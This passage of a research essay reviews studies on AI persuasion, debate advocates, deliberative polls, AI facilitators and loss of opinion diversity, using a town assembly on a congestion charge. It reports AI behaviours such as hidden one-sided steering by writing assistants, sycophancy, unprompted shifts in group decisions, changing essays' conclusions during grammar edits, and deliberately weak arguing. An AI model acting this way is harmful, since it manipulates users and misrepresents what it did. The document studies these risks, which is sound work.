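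Building a persuasive AI advocate takes less money than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A traders' association could afford something similar, as could anyone who wanted an advocate without the safeguards of a commercial model.

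Organisers who run both advocates can do a lot to limit fabrication by telling them to use only accurate arguments. When Costello and colleagues gave standard GPT-4o this instruction, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11. Without the instruction, the two effects had been about equal. The instruction can't stop an advocate from misleading people by leaving things out, but an opponent has a reason to supply what is missing. It also doesn't help if a lobby brings its own advocate and writes the instructions.

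Two AI advocates can overwhelm a listener with claims even if both are truthful. If each makes 37 claims per conversation, a member who talks to both would hear 74, far more than anyone could check in an evening. Limiting each AI to the length and speed of human messages would reduce the total to about 24.

Using advocates doesn't remove the risk of capture if both run on one company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. In Costello and colleagues' final experiment, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which most people would welcome. But a company with a stake in road pricing could use the same kind of control to make its model argue weakly against the charge. Organisers could guard against this by using models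 from different companies and testing each on both sides before the assembly meets.

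## Deliberative polls and AI-run group discussion

The persuasion trials put one person in front of one chatbot. An assembly has 53 people in it, and each of them also listens to the other 52. Political scientists had a method for groups like this long before chatbots. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a few days learning about the issues and discussing them, and then answers the questionnaire again. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

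### A weekend with both designs in it

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers used people and paper for jobs that an organiser might now give to AI.

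| Stage | What happened | Closest AI design |
|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before seeing any materials | None |
| Briefing | They received the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked | Balanced assistant |
| Small groups | About 13 people, mixed at random, went through the arguments with a moderator trained to give no hint of their own views | Balanced assistant acting as facilitator |
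| Plenary sessions | Each group put questions it had agreed on to panels of experts with competing views | Advocate panel |
| Fact-checking | Neutral checkers answered further questions | Balanced assistant |
| Final questionnaire | Participants rated the proposals again in private, without a vote | None |

The order matters because the participants had already read and discussed a balanced account before they met the competing experts, so they had something to check the experts against. They also chose the questions. One worry about AI debate was that an advocate might win by getting the judge to accept its framing of the issue, which is harder when the audience chooses the questions.

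More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. This suggests that open bias was rare, but it doesn't rule out a slant that participants didn't notice.

### Parties that moved the same way

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. On these, most Democrats were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15% of each party had given the most extreme answer. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without going to Dallas, and their answers barely changed.

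One might imagine the two parties meeting in the middle, but they seldom did.

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

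On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, though some of these shifts were tiny. Where the gap narrowed, it was usually because one party moved further than the other. On the minimum wage, participants heard from people in other parts of the country that a single national figure ignored local differences, and support for $15 fell in both parties, much more among Democrats. A mediator looking for a compromise might instead have suggested $11.

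We would expect this if people had learned something that mattered to both sides, but also if the briefing or the experts had been slanted. However, a slant toward one party wouldn't easily explain why Republicans moved toward the Democrats on all five polarized immigration proposals while Democrats moved toward the Republicans on the minimum wage.

Democrats and Republicans also came to view each other more warmly. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People who began with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. Ten Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. That group is very small, though, and someone who starts at 5 has little room to go down.

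Over the weekend, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that hadn't been extremely polarized. Fishkin and colleagues note that some of the effects later faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later.

Some of what moved people may have come from other participants rather than from the briefing or the experts. Only registered voters could take part, so no undocumented immigrants were in the room, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and their perspectives were part of the discussion. Similarly, a member of the assembly who is married to a night-shift nurse could bring that perspective to the discussion of the congestion charge. An AI can report that such nurses exist, but it has no personal connection to one.

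### What the discussion adds to the reading

Fishkin and colleagues think that replacing an assembly's weekend of discussion with a good booklet, or a good balanced assistant, would fail. They say that in polls where researchers separated the components, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

The evidence they cite for this is more mixed than it sounds. In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether to expand the local airport and whether nearby towns should share tax revenue. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing before the airport, and the other half did the reverse. At the halfway point, both groups had received the same invitation and briefing and had chatted informally over coffee, but each had formally discussed a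 different issue.

The formal discussion explained most of the change on revenue sharing but had a smaller effect on the airport. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, suggests that this was because people had already heard and talked so much about the airport. If so, an assembly in a town that has argued about a congestion charge for years should expect its discussions to have less effect than those in a town that has hardly considered the idea.

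Most other studies have compared people who deliberated with people who received no information, or who received it and could use it as they liked. These studies don't show whether people would change just as much if someone pushed them to think hard about both sides on their own, which a chatbot could do cheaply.

The New Haven experiment also measured only the combined effect of the formal discussions, so it doesn't show whether the moderated groups or the competing experts mattered more. An organiser choosing between a balanced assistant and a set of advocates would want that comparison most. A deliberative poll is good evidence that the two designs can work together, but it gives the organiser little basis for choosing one if there isn't time for both.

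### Groups in which everyone agrees

Discussion can also drive people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. The groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, while those from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned before a discussion.

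Cass Sunstein gives two causes of polarization in like-minded groups. First, people adjust their views toward what those around them seem to approve of. Second, most of the arguments such a group has favor one side, which can produce polarization even if every member reasons perfectly.

In the congestion charge example, suppose a group of cyclists knows only the six favourable facts out of the ten, and each cyclist starts with two. With a weight of +0.5 per fact, each begins with log-odds of +1.0, or a probability of 0.73 that the charge works. After sharing all six facts, they all reach +3.0, or 0.95. A group of traders who each know two of the four unfavourable facts goes from 0.27 to 0.12 in the same way. The gap between the groups grows from 0.46 to 0.83, even though nobody has bullied anyone or made a mistake. If the cyclists and traders had instead shared all their facts with each other,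 everyone would have ended at 0.73.

Deliberative polls seem to avoid this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked at 372 small groups in 21 polls, for a total of 2,601 group-issue pairs. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme about as often as they moved away from it, and these shifts averaged out to close to zero. Individual participants still changed their opinions, by an average of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups also didn't drift toward the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. These members and the rest moved toward each other, and if anything the advantaged moved slightly further.

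Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, is an author of this study too, so he is helping to evaluate his own method. But Luskin and colleagues give an explanation specific enough for an organiser to use. Deliberative polls don't ask a group to reach a decision, they discourage votes and shows of hands along the way, and they randomly assign a random sample of people to groups.

The assembly can't copy all of this, because it has to recommend something. It can still mix drivers and bus passengers at random, and avoid any show of hands before a secret ballot at the end. Giving supporters and opponents of the charge separate AI advocates to consult in private would have the opposite effect. Each camp would hear the arguments it had missed for its own side and none of the other side's, which is roughly what happened to the cyclists and traders.

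### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The results of past polls can serve as a standard for chatbots. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four American polls. About half the proposals were on how chatbots should behave, and the rest were on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six popular chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed some of the proposals, and the rest were a control group who talked about travel.

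These chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone, and the researchers encouraged people to treat them as discussion partners. This makes the study one of the better tests of how an ordinary single assistant affects people's opinions. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of people said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views.

On average, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no such pattern. All six chatbots had similar effects. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring people closer together.

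| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' averages | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Spread of views (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on political questions, +0.10 on chatbot questions |

The change of +0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. The rise in the spread was significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared people's views before and after the conversation, but not when they compared it with the control group (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may therefore be unrelated to discussing the proposals.

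A chatbot can shift overall opinion as a deliberative poll does without also narrowing the gap between the parties. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 8 on average and an equal number of Republicans rate it at 3. If a chatbot raises both averages by half a point, overall support rises by half a point and the gap stays at 5. If a poll raises only the Republican average, to 4, overall support also rises by half a point, but the gap falls to 4.

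Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference. A chatbot that told both supporters and opponents they were right would tend to push them apart. They didn't test this, and the same three researchers say they aren't sure in Kroner Dale and colleagues, a less formal discussion of the results. The people who talked to chatbots also met nobody from the other party, questioned no experts and spent ten minutes on the subject instead of a weekend, and any of these could explain the difference. Walter's experiments showed that chatbots can narrow political differences when researchers set them up to, so the result probably reflects how chatbots are ordinarily used rather than a limit on what they can do.

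The comparison also isn't randomised. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, with different people. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, on which the Dallas poll had produced some of its largest shifts, because too much had changed since then.

How encouraging this result is depends on whether the polls moved people in the right direction. Hewitt and colleagues treat a poll as a fair process whose results deserve some respect, though they accept that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing. They also warn that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving them bad arguments or only one side of the issue. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and would treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

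### An AI in the moderator's chair

An AI can join the group as its one neutral party instead of talking to each member separately. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts a group statement from people's written opinions, then revises it based on their criticisms.

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports that people who used the AI mediator were more satisfied than people with a human mediator. It also raises an objection, citing Lazar and Manuali among others. People deliberate partly to have a voice and to feel that others recognise it, and a machine that processes their contributions may leave them feeling unheard.

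A later Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to be careful about using satisfaction as a measure. In the study, 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group had five minutes to discuss three of the charities by text chat, and each member then privately wrote down how to divide the money. Groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

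The larger of the two experiments had 675 participants. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected signs of trouble, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
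| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in who spoke (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither AI significantly increased agreement. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, but agreement had little room to rise because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The promise of more say over the donations probably encouraged groups to agree. A harder question, such as whether a nurse should pay £5 to get to work, might have given a facilitator more disagreement to work on.

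People still preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because everyone had been included. But the last row of the table shows that the quiet members stayed about as quiet as before. People may have felt included because the AI acknowledged what they had said. That is worth something, but it wouldn't have helped an organiser who wanted to hear more from the nurse.

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups with the questioning AI gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarising AI gave it 3.8 points less. The average charity got a third of the money in its round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical charity's share. These comparisons were exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 chances for a difference to appear by luck. But both differences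 had p-values below 0.001, so luck alone is unlikely to explain them.

Nobody had told either AI to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and think the cause was repetition. For example, three members of the assembly might suggest giving cycle lanes 20%, 25% and 60% of the revenue from the charge. In an ordinary conversation, people might laugh at the 60% and forget it. If a facilitator lists all three figures, 60% becomes one of the options, and people adjust toward it.

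That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. If repetition were the whole cause, the summarising AI should have shifted the money more, but for the Global Fund for Women the questioning AI did. Whatever the cause, a balanced assistant steered a decision without any slanted facts or arguments. To detect this, the organisers would have to run the same discussion with and without the assistant and compare the results, because an audit of its answers to political questions would have missed it.

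A facilitator that looks for common ground may also bring back group polarization. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of four discuss Dutch climate policies with one of two AIs. One summarised the discussion and suggested compromises. The other used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to work out whose views were missing, and presented evidence for those views. More people moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the AI suggested compromises, while more stayed where they were when it presented missing views.

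The study is little more than a pilot, since it had only 16 participants, all students on one course, and no group without an AI. The second AI is still an interesting hybrid. It has no side of its own and argues for people who are absent, so in an assembly with no night-shift workers, it might bring up the nurse. It resembles the devil's advocates described earlier, except that its objections come from views that real people have expressed.

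### An AI that only asks questions

Even a summary gives people something to react to. An AI can avoid this through Socratic dialogue, asking people for their reasons and offering none itself. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments on such dialogue with 5,000 participants in total.

In the first experiment, an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position on gun regulation related to mental health. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those who instead wrote down their reflections, worked with an AI on managing their emotions or had an AI correct their grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and identity checks for voters. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and they also gave more money to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

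In the transcripts, people considered other points of view more often but their arguments didn't get better, which suggests that the effect didn't come from discovering that their arguments were weak. It was strongest among people who weren't very confident to begin with, took their cues from political leaders or seldom spoke to supporters of the other party. Only part of the effect remained after a month, and it hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed.

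People's views became more moderate here without an opponent, which complicates the case for advocates. Zhu and colleagues found that people who argued for their own view against an AI moved further toward the other side than people who wrote an essay. Part of the benefit of a debate may come from having to explain one's views to something that responds, and not only from the opposing arguments.

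But questions can't supply a fact that nobody in the conversation knows, so a shopkeeper questioned this way might become less certain about the charge without learning what happened to shops in other towns. And the experiments compared Socratic questions with writing exercises and grammar correction, not with advocates or a balanced summary.

### Who would turn up

All these results come from people who had agreed to take part. Some people might refuse if they knew an AI would be involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described deliberation events to 1,850 Germans and varied whether a human or an AI would do a particular job, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions or checking facts.

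When an AI ran the discussion, people were 0.30 points less interested in taking part and rated the quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower. These gaps are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, because answers varied a lot from person to person. Their size is less worrying than the fact that the reluctance came from people who distrusted AI. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of event.

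An assembly could therefore send out invitations at random and still end up with mostly people who like AI. Deliberative polls depend on a representative sample, and ordinary recruitment already has trouble reaching people with little interest in politics. In the German survey, education and income made no significant difference to people's willingness to take part, so an organiser who checked only that members matched the town on those measures wouldn't notice that AI sceptics were underrepresented.

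People were also wary of letting an AI summarise contributions or highlight arguments, though researchers regard these as among its most promising uses. They didn't mind it checking facts, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think it does less reliably.

The respondents were imagining an event rather than attending one, which may be why they were less enthusiastic than the people who had used the Habermas Machine. But anyone deciding whether to accept an invitation also has to imagine the event. The organisers could say in the invitation exactly what the AI will do, and offer a printed briefing and a human moderator to people who would rather not deal with it. They could also ask everyone they invite, including those who decline, what they think of AI, and check whether those who attend differ from those who don't.

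## Do advocates keep views diverse?

Random selection gives an assembly people with different information and opinions, but the assembly loses some of that variety if it deters AI sceptics from joining. It could lose more if all 53 members rely on one AI assistant to explain the congestion charge. Openly partisan AI advocates look like an obvious remedy because they are designed to disagree.

Variety helps a group's judgment in two ways. Members with different information can share it, as the cyclists and traders would if they pooled their ten facts. And when members make different mistakes, some of those mistakes cancel out in an average or a vote.

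### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose ten people each estimate how much the charge would reduce shop takings. Their estimates are equally noisy, with variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. This is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same one. The total of n estimates has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because each person contributes s² and each pair contributes 2rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

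s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first.

| Correlation r | Variance of the average of ten, as a share of one person's | Number of independent estimates it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.2 |

If one person's estimate is typically off by 5 percentage points, the average of ten such estimates is typically off by 2.2 points when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.1 and by 4.5 points when it is 0.8.

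Sharing one assistant raises r, because members then share its mistakes. But it may also make each member better informed, which lowers s². Suppose the assistant raises r from 0.1 to 0.8. The average of all 53 members then has 80% of one person's variance instead of 12%, so the assistant would have to cut each member's variance by about 85% to leave the group as accurate as before. A very good assistant might manage this on a question of fact. These values of r are illustrative, since none of the studies below estimated r.

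The same formula applies to ten advocates built on one model. If they all rely on the council's faulty footfall figures, they all make the same mistake, whichever side they argue. Assigning opposing sides can help, because r can be negative if one advocate tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low. With two advocates and r = −0.5, only 25% of the variance remains, compared with 50% for two independent sources. Assigning sides can therefore cancel out slant, but not mistakes in the model the advocates share.

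Variety matters for the nurse's £5 too, because somebody has to think of the nurse.

### Variety within members and between them

*The convergence paradox* points out that sameness describes a collection and tells us little about any one person in it. It cites a study in which individual texts became more creative with AI while the whole set became less varied. Similarly, each member of a group can learn more while the group's knowledge as a whole becomes less varied.

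| Arrangement | What each member hears | How members' information differs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one balanced assistant | Both sides | Very little |
| Everyone hears the same two advocates | Both sides | Very little |
| Each camp consults only its own advocate | One side | A lot between camps, little within them |
| Members read up on the charge themselves | Whatever they find | Probably a lot |

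A panel of advocates that everyone hears therefore does little more than a shared assistant to keep members' views diverse. It may give each member a wider range of arguments, which is a separate benefit.

Members don't need to keep different views for the sake of being different. If all 53 know all ten facts, they all reach 0.73 and have lost nothing. They lose out when their shared source has omitted something and they have stopped looking elsewhere.

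### Wording, arguments and conclusions

Researchers who study homogenization, the loss of variety in a population, measure different things. People can use the same words for different opinions, or reach the same opinion for different reasons.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a GPT-3 writing assistant with hidden instructions to argue one side. The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post took that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the assistant that argued in favour of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. More than half of the people whose own view the assistant contradicted still thought its suggestions were balanced.

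*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study of 2,582 people, again found that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped". The notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was more specific because it quoted the side the chatbot would argue for.

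These shifts don't necessarily make people's views more alike, since everyone may move by the same amount. But if the shift is a mistake, everyone makes the same one.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied what models write when nobody has given them a side. They sent 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add little real variety. That would be a problem for organisers who plan to use different companies' models as advocates.

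These scores reflect both wording and ideas, and they don't measure political conclusions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores also make the models look more alike than they are. The original study compared its scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

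Some real sameness remained, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But neither study has a human comparison, and people may also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people but suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also asked the model to be original, for example by telling it that it was a poet who avoided clichés. The texts became less alike, and among answers that fitted a clear idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. An organiser who tells ten advocates to be original may therefore get ten different speeches with few new arguments.

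Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured wording, arguments and conclusions together. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The 27 who relied on it heavily wrote essays that closely resembled one another. These writers used about half as many pronouns as people who wrote alone, and drew more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. Neutral essays were also 69% more common among them. The other 28, who mostly asked for information or advice or didn't use the chatbot, wrote essays about as varied as those of people without one.

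Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, then compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly moved the essays toward supporting self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers had asked only for better grammar.

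If an assembly lets AI tidy up its members' written submissions, the AI could remove their personal experience. A nurse might write, "There's no bus when my shift starts," and the tidied version might say that transport options for shift workers merit consideration.

AI can also widen a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot did so even when people knew it was AI. Hewitt and colleagues found that ten-minute conversations with AI left opinions no closer together than before. The evidence that AI makes people more alike is therefore stronger for what they write with it than for what they believe after talking to it.

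### Panels of AI personas

Organisers could try to restore variety with a panel of AI personas. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, measured how much variety AI groups start with by giving groups of five agents the same questionnaires that people answered in 12 citizens' assemblies. The average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average only to 9.5.

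Flechtner set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so it isn't surprising that copies of one model were alike. The mixed groups are a fairer test, and they had half as much variety as humans. In discussions, the agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. However, nobody had assigned them sides, whereas an organiser would assign sides to advocates.

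In a smaller test, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five groups with similar views and gave each agent one group's views. The average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the agents didn't reason together any better, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index. This index tests whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. For each pair of members, it compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations with the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these correlations. If two members' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the pair scores 0.6.

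Human assemblies' scores rose by about 0.10 on average. The personas' scores fell by 0.06, but with only 60 discussions, that drop could be due to chance. The personas came to agree more about the considerations but no more about what to do. This is a serious weakness in agents meant to decide for people, but less serious in advocates, whose listeners decide for themselves.

Giving each viewpoint one agent also distorts how common each view appears. On energy, one of Flechtner's three topics, the five groups contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people, so three of the five agents spoke for only 5 of the 29 members. This is a good way to hear unusual arguments, but it would mislead anyone who judged support for a view by counting agents.

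Personas can also misrepresent the people they stand for. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 Korean personas, each with an age, sex, education, region and life story. The average gap between the personas' answers and the public's was 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on which of six models was used. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, personas run on the main model, GPT-6 Sol, got the direction of the difference right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

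The personas also varied too little within each group. Two personas with the same sex, age, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people matched in the same way. An assembly might therefore learn little more from ten personas of night-shift nurses than from one, and that one could be wrong about what nurses think. Agents that interview the person they represent, like those of Anthis and colleagues, at least start with better information.

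Jang and colleagues then had groups of six personas, three on each side, discuss a question for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, but apparently not mainly because they persuaded one another. With five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each persona could see only its own earlier turns. On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test, it also made little difference whether a group started out divided or unanimous.

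A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position prevented most of these changes. Organisers can therefore keep advocates on their assigned sides fairly easily, but this doesn't mean the advocates engage with one another. Rooms where no agent changed sides scored higher for respect and for replying to others than rooms where some did.

Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 agents on people who had answered the poll's first survey. Among the real participants who chose a side, 59% wanted to finish the reactors both before and after the three-day session. With all six models, most agents ended up wanting to halt construction. The agents were also less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than one given without a source.

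These personas couldn't stand in for the public, but they might be useful for finding arguments. During a debate, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The study couldn't test whether real people hold those reasons, so an assembly would have to compare the list with the reasons its own members give.

### When several chatbots agree

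A panel whose members all take the same side can make its listeners' views less diverse. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two issues with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots shared a position, and the content was the same regardless of how many delivered it. When they disagreed with the person, three chatbots shifted opinions toward their side by 0.5 points on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot had no such effect. Five were no more persuasive than three.

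With more chatbots, people felt more pressure to agree, but they didn't report being more influenced by the information. In written answers, 20% of those with five chatbots mentioned this pressure, compared with 3% of those with one.

Giving weight to agreement makes sense if the advisers are independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will be right 93% of the time when they all agree. Three copies of one such adviser always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

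In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how much one dissenting AI adviser matters. In their main experiment, 260 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after hearing from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. On the income questions, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, and 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them.

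Three advisers made people more accurate than one did on two of the three kinds of question, and five gave no further benefit. When five advisers split three to two, hearing from them didn't make people significantly more accurate. A debate pair is always split evenly, so it puts no pressure on members to join a majority, but they have to work out for themselves which side is right.

People's wariness of AI may not protect them from a large panel of AI advocates. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was an AI, but they became less reluctant when AI agents made up a large share of the group. A panel rigged to support the charge could therefore do more harm than one slanted chatbot making the same arguments.

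### Variety from hardened camps

Advocates could also keep opinions apart by making each side surer of itself. In Song, Tan and colleagues' experiment, talking to five chatbots that agreed with a person made that person's opinion more extreme by 0.58 points. The shift was 0.13 points with three chatbots and 0.25 with one, so it didn't grow steadily with the number of chatbots. Still, the five-chatbot result suggests a risk in giving each camp its own panel, and people who choose their own chatbots may well choose agreeable ones.

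Song and colleagues note that studies of social media have often found that exposure to opposing views increases polarization. In their own study, however, an opposing chatbot changed many students' answers about economic growth. The results may differ because the students could reply to the chatbot instead of just reading.

An advocate's effect may also depend on whether it fits people's picture of its side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one, and polarization fell when the chatbot defied their expectations. If this carries over to local politics, an advocate for the charge might harden opponents less if it argued from a shopkeeper's point of view than if it sounded like a typical cycling campaigner.

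An assembly split into hardened camps also has less variety than its wide spread of opinions suggests. Suppose 27 members end up completely in favour of the charge and 26 completely against it. The spread is about as wide as possible, but if each camp only repeats its advocate, the 53 members provide only two independent sources of information.

Members could protect the variety of their views by listing their reasons for and against the charge before they hear from any AI. The nurse's bus would then be on the list even if neither advocate mentioned it. If members listed their reasons again afterwards, the organisers could compare the two sets of lists. If the lists grew longer but fewer reasons appeared on only one member's list, the AI would have given members a wider range of reasons but made their lists more alike.

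## Who chooses the advocates, and what the law requires

The organisers of an assembly can make sure that all 53 members hear every advocate, but nobody can arrange this for the rest of the town. A resident who wants an AI's opinion of the congestion charge picks one app and may never consult another. Even if the assembly and the app market had the same two advocates, each would have to persuade people who had just heard its opponent in the assembly, but would only have to keep its own users in the market.

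### How one audience becomes two

Suppose a town is evenly split over the charge, and each resident uses either a chatbot that supports it or one that opposes it. At first people choose by price, or take whatever came with their phone, so half of each chatbot's users disagree with it. Each month, a tenth of the people who disagree with their chatbot get annoyed and switch, while everyone else keeps theirs. After a year, only 14% of residents have a chatbot that disagrees with them, although nobody set out to avoid the other side.

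The chatbots may then change too. If a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, and 86% of those users oppose the charge, the chatbot's answers will probably become more hostile to it. That would drive out the remaining supporters faster. Fewer users would also object to the answers, because those who used to object would have left.

How far this sorting goes depends on how many satisfied users also switch. If 5% of them switch each month, out of curiosity or for a better price, the sorting stops when a third of residents still have a chatbot that disagrees with them. People who regularly use both chatbots don't get sorted at all.

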